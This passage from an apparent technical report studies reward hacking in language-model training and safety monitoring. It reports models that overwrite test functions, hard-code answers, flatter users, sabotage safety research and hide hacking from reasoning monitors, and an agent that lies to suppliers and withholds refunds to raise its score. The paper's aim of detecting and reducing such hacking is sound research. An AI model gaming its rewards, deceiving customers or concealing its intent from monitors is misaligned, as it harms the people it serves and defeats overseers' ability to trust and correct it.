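A dropped episode contributes nothing to the policy update. A missed hack keeps its full reward, and its advantage is higher than it would be with no monitor, because the caught hacks no longer raise the average reward. Only the larger penalty pushes the policy away from hacking overall. With a penalty of 0.5, a caught hack still scores slightly above average, so training keeps reinforcing it.

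False alarms do more harm with a penalty than with dropping. Dropping removes 20 correct solutions from training, while a penalty of 1 gives each of them an advantage of −0.38, so the policy learns to avoid them. If the monitor tends to flag unusual but honest approaches, the policy will unlearn them.

Under GRPO, the comparison within a group can cancel a penalty. On a very hard problem, a group of 16 might contain 15 failures and one hack. A penalty of 1 gives the hack the same score as the failures, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns no more than if the pipeline had dropped the hack. A larger penalty pushes the policy away from the hack, but group normalisation makes a penalty of 20 no stronger than a penalty of 2.

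### Dropping and penalising in practice

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares these choices by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO in three environments. In the coding environment, the model can overwrite the function that tests its code. In medical chat, it can agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In biography writing, where the reward gives extra weight to detail, it can invent facts. The researchers ran each setting with ten random seeds. Without a monitor, the model ended up hacking the reward in all ten coding runs.

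The monitor was either a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, or a judge, which is a larger language model that reads the reply. On test data from the coding environment, the probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other replies. The judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%. If flagged episodes were dropped from the batch of 1,000 at those rates, hacks would make up 12% of the remaining episodes with the probe and 8% with the judge.

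In the coding environment, the researchers compared dropping flagged replies with giving each one a fixed penalty and with applying a penalty proportional to the monitor's score. They also varied the size of the penalty and the monitor's threshold. Hacking became less common as the penalties grew relative to the rest of the reward (correlation −0.65). Penalties half the size of the reward for a correct solution did not reduce hacking, and neither did monitors set to flag very little.

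Training against a monitor can weaken it, and larger penalties made this more likely. With proportional penalties at double weight, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. When the monitor was a probe, dropping flagged episodes prevented the more worrying form of weakening, but some of those runs still learned hacks that the probe did not recognise. When the monitor was the judge, dropping had no advantage over penalties.

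Wong and colleagues recommend dropping flagged episodes when the monitor is a probe. In medical chat, they combined dropping with a more sensitive threshold and easier training problems. Hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of runs without the loophole, and performance fell by 1.2 points. In biography writing, the same approach reduced hacking by 9 points, because the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged. Penalties from a stronger, more sensitive judge reduced hacking in that task by 86.2 points.

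A more sensitive monitor also flags more honest work. At its most sensitive setting in the coding environment, the probe caught 88% of hacks but wrongly flagged 40% of other replies. In the batch of 1,000, it would flag about 494 episodes, 318 of them honest.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose mistakes were random, so the model could not learn a pattern in them. In the coding environment, working code earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns 3 more. With a penalty of 3 points and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25 if 35% of honest attempts succeed.

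The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If the monitor is right with probability $a$ and honest attempts succeed with probability $s$, a hack earns $0.5 + 3(1-a)$ and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$. Honesty pays better when

$$a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}.$$

The monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time if the success rate is 35%, and more than 90% of the time if it is 20%. This fits the finding that easier problems reduced hacking, although they also reduced it without a monitor, with only 60% of runs hacking.

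Dropping has no such threshold. A better monitor reduces the number of hacks that training rewards, but any hack left in the data still earns the full 3.5 points, more than the average honest attempt.

### When perfect labels are not enough

Even dropping every hack may not stop a model from learning to hack. Wong and colleagues did this with perfect labels in the coding environment, and hacking still took over in four of ten runs. They counted a reply as a hack only if it both overwrote the tests and gave a wrong solution. Replies that overwrote the tests but solved the problem stayed in the data and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests. The researchers suggest using a monitor sensitive enough to flag these replies as well.

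Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide a theory that helps to explain this. They consider an automatic check that accepts every correct reply but also accepts some hacks. Let $q$ be the share of hacks among accepted replies, and let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, hacked and rejected replies more likely. The share of hacks grows if and only if

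$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if learning to give correct replies instead of rejected ones also favours hacks over correct replies. That could happen when many correct replies also overwrite the tests. The second term is never negative and grows with the share of hacks, so more hacking can lead to still more hacking.

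In the batch of 1,000, a penalty of 1 gives a caught hack the same score as a failure. Hacks then make up 5% of the fully rewarded episodes, down from a third, which shrinks the second term by 85% if the directions stay the same. The remaining hacks may disappear or spread, depending mainly on the first term.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record looks the same whether or not the accepted replies include hacks. Finding the missed hacks therefore requires information from outside the record, such as the results of people checking a sample of successful episodes.

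### Removing hacks before reinforcement learning

Many language models learn from a stronger model's worked answers before reinforcement learning begins, and these answers can contain hacks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can earn the reward by disabling the test.

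OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as is common practice. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were hacks. Six of eight models did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on the examples, several of these six learned to hack, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of its final test attempts.

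The researchers then removed every hack from the examples and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its hacking rate stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning also kept the hacking rate below 20% and let honest performance improve, even though a caught hack still earned 0.25 to 0.75 points, more than a failed attempt.

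Conditions were ideal for filtering because every arithmetic answer can be checked exactly. A filter that missed a tenth of the hacks would have left about 19 of them, and the experiment does not show whether so few could start the behaviour. Filtering the examples would also not protect the two models that discovered hacks on their own. A penalty might protect them, and in this experiment it required only a program that could detect changes to the files, without access to the right answers.

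### Honest answers that still taught hacking

An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result. Researchers gave it programming problems that each included a wrong test, and told it to pass the tests even if that required a special case in the code. It hacked in 28% of attempts. They discarded the hacks, inspected the remaining solutions by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on these honest solutions without the instruction to pass the tests. The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same type. When they kept the instruction during fine-tuning, hacking fell.

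The written reasoning that came with the honest solutions still showed the effect of the instruction. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them. Fine-tuning without the instruction probably taught the model to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

Filtering most likely worked in one case and failed in the other because of how the data was generated. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini had an ordinary prompt and cheated only occasionally, when it couldn't find a solution, so most of its other answers were probably ordinary attempts. Every GPT-4o-mini solution came from a prompt that encouraged cheating, and removing the hacks did not remove the prompt's influence on the remaining solutions.

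The relationship between the model that produced the data and the model trained on it may also matter. Subliminal learning is an effect in which a model fine-tuned on another model's output picks up traits that the text never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes the standard demonstration, in which a model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes shows the same preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same model. GPT-4o-mini was trained on its own output, while the Countdown-Code models were trained on output from a different model family.

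Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because other OpenAI models also hacked more after training on the GPT-4o-mini solutions without the instruction than with it. Subliminal learning may also depend on the training method. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

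Developers who filter data should record the prompt that produced each example, because removing only the visible misconduct may not be enough if the prompt encouraged misconduct.

### Changing the instruction

Dropping a flagged episode also discards anything useful in it. Inoculation prompting keeps the episode but adds an instruction that requests the bad behaviour, such as a system prompt telling the model to give dangerous sports advice. Developers leave this instruction out when they deploy the model. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and shows the behaviour much less when the instruction is absent. The paper also reports that Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6.

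A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Treat hacking as a single choice with probability $p$. Training on a hack raises $\log p$, and the resulting change in the log-odds of hacking is proportional to $1-p$. If the model hacks 1% of the time under a neutral instruction and 80% of the time when told to hack, then $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.2 when the instruction is to hack. Each hack therefore changes the model less, and some of that change may apply only when the instruction is present.

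Asking for hacks during reinforcement learning has the drawback of producing more of them. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues address this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. Their method generates replies under an instruction that discourages misconduct, then trains the model on those replies as if the instruction had permitted it. The GPT-4o-mini experiment did roughly the reverse, generating replies under an instruction that encouraged hacking and then leaving that instruction out of the training prompt. Recontextualisation reduced overfitting to evaluation criteria, special-casing of wrong tests, overwriting of test functions and sycophancy.

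Neither method needs a monitor if the developer changes the instruction for every episode. In the batch of 1,000, the 20 missed hacks would then have the permissive instruction too. But the developer has to know roughly what behaviour to name in the instruction, which is difficult for a kind of disaster that nobody has foreseen.

### Mixed results for inoculation

Much of the interest in inoculation prompting comes from work on broader misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tested.

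Jose and Stastny found a similar benefit with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with wrong tests, using five runs per condition. The model learned to hack almost every time and became more misaligned as it did. When an instruction called hacking acceptable, it still learned to hack but was about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack.

They also tried delivering the same message earlier, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when questioned, but became more misaligned after learning to hack than it did without the documents. Average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. For this model, the message helped only when it accompanied the training episodes.

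A replication at the UK AI Security Institute was less encouraging. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo-7B under six instructions, which ranged from forbidding hacking to requesting it. The model learned to hack under all six, and soonest when asked to. Misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts on two tests, one where the model could disrupt a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague.

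This is weak evidence against inoculation because each instruction was tested in only one run. Hacking also did not consistently make the institute's models misaligned, so there was little misalignment for inoculation to prevent. In the institute's main runs without synthetic documents, even the most misaligned models had overall misalignment rates of only 4.0–6.4%. Jose and Stastny used more runs and a larger model, but they tested only that one model.

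Inoculation can also interfere with the task. In Countdown-Code, it nearly eliminated hacking once the researchers removed the instruction, but honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Removing hacks from the examples or penalising them each preserved honest performance better.

### Hiding a behaviour or removing it

An inoculated model can still misbehave when a user types the instruction used in training. Africa and Holmes tested this on three models with roughly 30 billion parameters each, using a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. In the tests of harmful advice and unpopular tastes where the comparison was informative, the models gave misaligned answers 12–32% of the time when prompted with the instruction or a close variant.

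Their own method replaces the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They train the token to represent the bad behaviour, use it as the instruction during fine-tuning, and remove it before deployment. This reduced the rate to at most 8%.

The table shows their results for Qwen3.6-27B after fine-tuning on programming solutions written only to pass the tests. It gives the share of new problems on which the model hard-coded the answers.

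| Training method | No instruction (%) | Instruction typed in (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| Inoculation in English | 4.9 | 75.6 |
| Inoculation with a removed token | 4.4 | 29.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the model hard-coded answers 31.5% of the time when asked to, so the token did not make it more likely to comply with such requests. Both inoculated models wrote correct code for about 65% of the problems. But the token method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and an attacker with access to the parameters could partly restore the harmful sports advice in two of the three models.

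Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. They compare it with gradient routing, which sends the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters that the developer deletes before deployment. Gradient routing let less of the unwanted behaviour through, but in the sports-advice test it preserved less of the useful behaviour in two of the three models. Gradient routing still depends on the flags, because a hack that the monitor misses can change the parameters that remain.

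## Measuring and reviewing rare cases when records have been clipped or filtered

People who review a model's safety read logs, benchmark scores and usage reports, and seldom watch the model work. Clipping or filtering can hide a rare high-stakes case in any of these records, even if training handled the case correctly.

Suppose that in 10,000 episodes the warehouse robot hits ten people and drops 490 parcels. A log that stores only clipped rewards records −1 for all 500 failures. A reviewer with time to watch 50 recordings has to pick them at random from the 500, with about a 35% chance of seeing no collisions. If the log also stored the raw rewards, the reviewer could sort by them and watch the ten collisions first.

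### Benchmark scores without the flagged runs

Evaluators have to decide how to score runs in which a model cheated. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 10. It scores 70% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 67% if the evaluator leaves those ten runs out. Leaving them out can bias the score, because if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, its average no longer includes the hardest tasks. Someone who sees only the 67% also can't tell that the model cheated in one run out of ten.

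Some evaluators publish a model's misconduct as well as its score. In Vending-Bench 2, run by the startup Andon Labs, models manage a simulated vending-machine business and are ranked by their final bank balance. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third and that Andon Labs also described how it achieved that result. The model fabricated confirmation letters, refused refunds for faulty goods, exploited errors in invoices and lied to suppliers. A published reasoning trace shows it deciding to ignore a customer's refund request because paying would lower its final score. If Andon Labs had published only the balance, the ranking would have rewarded this conduct and readers would not have known about it.

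Gray Swan, a security startup, measures cheating directly. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. With 50 chances a day, an agent would cheat about twice a day at 4.1% and once every two or three days at 0.8%.

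### Usage reports that drop small clusters

AI companies hold millions of conversations that nobody has time to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system, also called Clio, for analyzing them. A language model notes the topic of each conversation, an algorithm groups similar conversations into clusters, and another model writes a title and summary for each cluster. Analysts see the summaries but never the conversations. To protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or separate accounts. Anthropic explains that rare topics might be specific to individuals.

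That worry is reasonable, because *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries of this kind. But a rare and dangerous use of a chatbot is also a rare topic. If one person uses hundreds of conversations to plan an attack, the whole cluster is removed because it falls below the minimum number of accounts.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a similar system, which adds random noise to each cluster's size and releases nothing about a cluster whose noisy size is below 50. Its runs used an analysis size of 2,000 records, so a topic had to make up about 2.5% of them to be reported. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the same minimum would hide any kind of misuse rarer than about 1 in 5,000.

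A summary of a large cluster can also leave out a rare case. *CLIOPATRA* notes that the model writing the summary receives only a random sample of the cluster's conversations, in condensed form. If ten of 5,000 conversations are serious and the sample contains 50, it will include none of the ten about 90% of the time.

*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave three outside research groups summaries of about 250,000 conversations each, and asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially".

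The same document gives an example of how a hidden count can leak. If a report on 100 conversations rates user frustration as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%, readers can infer that the one remaining conversation was "high". A safety reviewer looking for the one extreme case wants to see that count, while a privacy engineer wants to hide it.

Anthropic's staff also removed or redacted 1.8–3.3% of the clusters they reviewed for the three groups, covering 3.0–4.3% of conversations. They gave the researchers a brief reason each time, so the researchers knew that something was missing. A report could avoid some of the loss from leaving out small clusters in a similar way, by pooling them into one line with the total number of conversations and the share that a monitor flagged. That line would reveal no topic, and reviewers would know to look further if the flagged share rose suddenly.

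Clio is good at finding harm that is widespread but mild. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated spam accounts whose pattern was invisible in any single conversation. It also helps show where safety classifiers flag too much or too little. However, Anthropic warns that Clio's summaries sometimes overstate safety problems, and that requiring the model to name a problem in every conversation will lead it to report problems in ordinary ones. Clio is therefore a poor tool for judging a single severe case, which someone has to read in full.

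### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and monitors read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

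Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

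If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A reviewer who tracked hacking words would have seen them fall by more than half while the number of hacks rose.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. It recommends leaving the reasoning alone and, if users need to see it, having a separate model write a clean version. Google says in its report, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

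This is stricter than the practice in the experiments on flagged episodes, where a monitor decided which episodes to drop or penalise. A developer who wants to train with a monitor can keep a second one only for measurement. The second monitor would need to check different evidence, such as the files the model changed, because training against one monitor that reads the model's reasoning may hide the hack from every other monitor that reads it.

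### What a clean record can establish

A complete and honest record may still contain no disasters, simply because it is too short. The rule of three gives the highest rate that such a record leaves plausible. If each of $n$ independent cases goes wrong with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

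If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A service that handles a billion queries a day could still have up to about three million failures a day within that bound.

The rule holds only if the reviewers would recognise every failure. If they would notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$. The rule also requires that nobody removed failures beforehand. The warehouse robot's filtered log has 9,990 perfect deliveries, so the rule gives a limit of 0.03%, although the robot's real collision rate is 0.1%.

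### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

A test query that gets a safe reply still carries information, because the model might have given a harmful reply with probability 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures that no test has produced. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect $m$ test queries of the kind the model will receive in use, and measure the probability $p$ that each draws a harmful reply.
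2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the logarithm of the fraction $S$ of queries that score at least as high. For the highest score, $S$ is $1/m$.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use. The forecast for the most dangerous of them is $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, which converts back to a probability through $p = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

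The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a broad class of distributions, $\log S$ is nearly linear in the score once the score is high enough.

Suppose the ten highest scores from 1,000 test queries lie exactly on a line, the tenth-highest probability is 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$), and the highest is 1 in 1,000 ($10^{-3}$). These represent the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000, so a tenfold increase in queries cuts the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase cuts it by another quarter, to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore $10^{-1.69}$, or about 1 in 49.

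Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

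The ten-score method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, because scores on ordinary queries were poor predictors of scores on extreme ones. The bell-curve fit had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-score method.

For the same reason, the forecast depends heavily on the few scores a filter is most likely to remove. The table shows what happens in the 1,000-query example when someone alters the highest scores before fitting the line.

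| Scores used for the forecast | Forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1 in 49 |
| Highest one deleted | 1 in 123 |
| Highest ten deleted | 1 in 2,500 |
| All probabilities clipped at 1 in 10,000 | No forecast, because the ten highest scores are identical |

After the ten deletions, the analyst treats the eleventh-highest score as the highest. The next ten scores also lie close together, so the fitted line implies that scores barely rise as the number of queries grows. The forecast is therefore lower than the 1 in 1,000 that the team had already measured in its test. Deleting the queries is right only if the company will also block such queries in use.

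Even when every score has been kept, the method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and attackers may change their queries once they see which ones fail. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, far less than the increase from a test set to billions of queries.

$p$ is also hard to measure in practice. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a telltale word in it. This takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

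### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) present a way to measure the probability of a harmful reply with less computation. They first showed that checking one reply per question can miss most of the questions a model sometimes answers harmfully. They put 313 harmful questions to five open models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

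Ten thousand replies per question is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They built an unsafe version of the model by steering its activations towards harmful compliance. They then sampled replies from the unsafe version and corrected for the difference between the two:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model rates reply $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the reply's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe model.

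For example, suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe version does so half the time. If the unsafe version makes every harmful reply 5,000 times more likely, each one gets a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling from the original model would need five million replies to be as accurate, and a sample of 500 would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time.

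In practice the weights vary a lot, because a harmful reply gets a very large weight if the original model might write it but the unsafe version seldom does. A few such replies can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the unsafe version close to the original. They either blend the two models' probabilities at each token or let the unsafe version write only the opening tokens and have the original finish the reply. They tune these settings on a tenth of the questions. The method then matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to measure risks near 1 in 10,000. Capping the weights would make the estimate vary even less, but it would also bias it downwards, because every cap removes some of the harmful probability.

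The researchers also had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated probability of about 5 in a trillion of giving a harmful answer to "How can I make someone feel inferior because of their gender?" When the question asked for ways to belittle someone based on their gender, the estimated probability was 1.5 in 1,000. Evaluators who delete near-duplicate questions from a test set may therefore delete the question most likely to get a harmful answer.

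The researchers could reliably predict the worst-case risk among 70% of the rewordings from their estimates for the other 30%. This test was easier than those of Jones and colleagues, because the predicted set was only about twice as large as the set used to predict it. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates. So far, the researchers have tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason in writing before answering.

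### Records that keep the tail

Engineers who clip rewards in training can still store the raw value beside the clipped one. They should also record the current limit, because the same clipped value can mean different things if the limit changes.

Instead of deleting flagged episodes, a pipeline can quarantine them. It moves each one out of the training data and into restricted storage, along with the monitor's version and score and the reason for the flag. If a better monitor becomes available, engineers can run it over the quarantined episodes to see which flags were false.

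Quarantine preserves only what the monitor caught, so reviewers also need a random sample of everything else. They can combine the two by weighting each case they read by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a reviewer reads conversation $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the estimated number of serious cases is

$$\hat T = \sum_{\text{serious cases found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

A case counts once if reviewers read its whole group, and 100 times if it comes from a 1% sample. Weighting can't recover a deleted case, because that case has no chance of being selected.

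### Reviewing a million conversations

Suppose a company's monitor flagged 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations. Reviewers read all the flagged ones and a random 1% of the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Serious cases found | Weight | Estimated serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 9,980 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The best estimate is 240 serious cases, of which the monitor flagged 40, or 17%. A company that read only the flagged conversations would have reported 40 cases and could not have estimated how many it had missed.

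But the estimate of 200 is based on only two conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the number of unflagged serious cases runs from about 25 to 720, so the monitor may have caught anywhere from 5% to 62% of all serious cases. It probably missed most of them, though the sample is not quite enough to establish that. If there had been only 40 unflagged cases, the same number the monitor caught, a 1% sample would still have included two or more of them about 6% of the time. If the sample had included none, the 95% upper limit under the rule of three would still have been about 300 unflagged cases.

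Dividing the unflagged conversations into strata by the monitor's score gives a better estimate for the same amount of reading. Suppose 20,000 conversations scored just below the threshold and contain 150 of the 200 missed cases. Reviewers could read 10% of that group, or 2,000 conversations, and use the other 7,980 readings on the remaining 978,000. The typical error of the estimate would fall from 141 cases to 86. Most of the remaining error would come from the lower-scoring group, where each serious case found stands for more than 120. If the scores were useless, so that only four of the 200 cases were in the upper group, the error would be about 154, only slightly higher than the 141 without strata.

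### Privacy, storage and reviewers' time

Quarantine puts the most sensitive conversations in one place, where a leak would do the most damage. A company can limit who opens them and set a date for deleting the text, but keep a record of the score, the reason for the flag and the reviewer's verdict. The random sample intrudes on more people. In the example, reviewers read 9,978 unflagged conversations that contained nothing serious. Companies that promise not to let staff read conversations for research will need a separate process, with its own rules, for safety review.

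Text and numbers need little storage. A million conversations at 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes, and a raw reward adds a few bytes per episode. Video needs more space. Ten thousand ten-minute recordings of the warehouse robot, at 15 megabytes a minute, take up 1.5 terabytes. Keeping only the ten flagged recordings and a random 100 of the others would reduce that to about 17 gigabytes, as long as the system picks the 100 before it deletes anything.

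Reviewers' time is the largest cost. At two minutes per conversation, reviewers find 40 serious cases in 67 hours of reading the flagged group, but only two in 333 hours of reading the random sample. To estimate the number of missed cases (200 here) to within 25%, they would have to read about 235,000 unflagged conversations, which is nearly four years' work for one person. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the work is also repetitive and can be distressing.

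A language model can do much of the first reading. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, which would be about $490 for the whole million. Scoring conversations for danger is a different task from summarising their topics, but the cost might be of the same order. People could then concentrate on the highest-scoring conversations, though they would still have to read a random sample of those the model rated harmless to find out which dangerous ones it misses.

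## Training objectives that give weight to the worst outcomes

A complete record lets reviewers find a rare disaster, but the policy learns to avoid such disasters only if the training objective gives them enough weight. Developers can set a separate limit on harm, train mainly on the worst episodes, or deliberately search for failures. Each approach depends on harm scores that still show how severe the harm was.

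### A separate score for harm

When one reward covers both helpfulness and harm, a cap on the reward can erase differences in harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Annotators ranked answers separately on each quality. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm.

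An ordinary reward model learns only from comparisons, so a score of zero has no meaning. The cost model also learns from the safety labels, which train it to give unsafe answers costs above zero and safe answers costs below zero. A developer can therefore set a limit on cost. The developer can also cap helpfulness scores without changing any cost.

Ideally, no answer would ever have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

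$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The training algorithm maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes. While the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. Once the model meets the limit, $\lambda$ falls again. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two goals as well.

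The researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, they added prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this method does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit, and develops a version with a high-confidence guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates its output.

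### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Under a limit on average cost, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, its average cost is −2.5, so it meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. Likewise, 99 answers at −10 would offset one at 900.

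One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model safer.

Their method, RePO, replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so an answer earns no credit for being safer than necessary. The two answers in the example then have an average cost of 2.5, which exceeds the limit. This clips only the safe end of the scale and leaves harmful costs unchanged. Safe answers in a batch train the model only for helpfulness, while unsafe ones also add a penalty that depends on their cost.

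| Starting model | Training | Safe answers according to the cost model (%) | Safe answers according to GPT-4 (%) | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0 | 23.7 | – |
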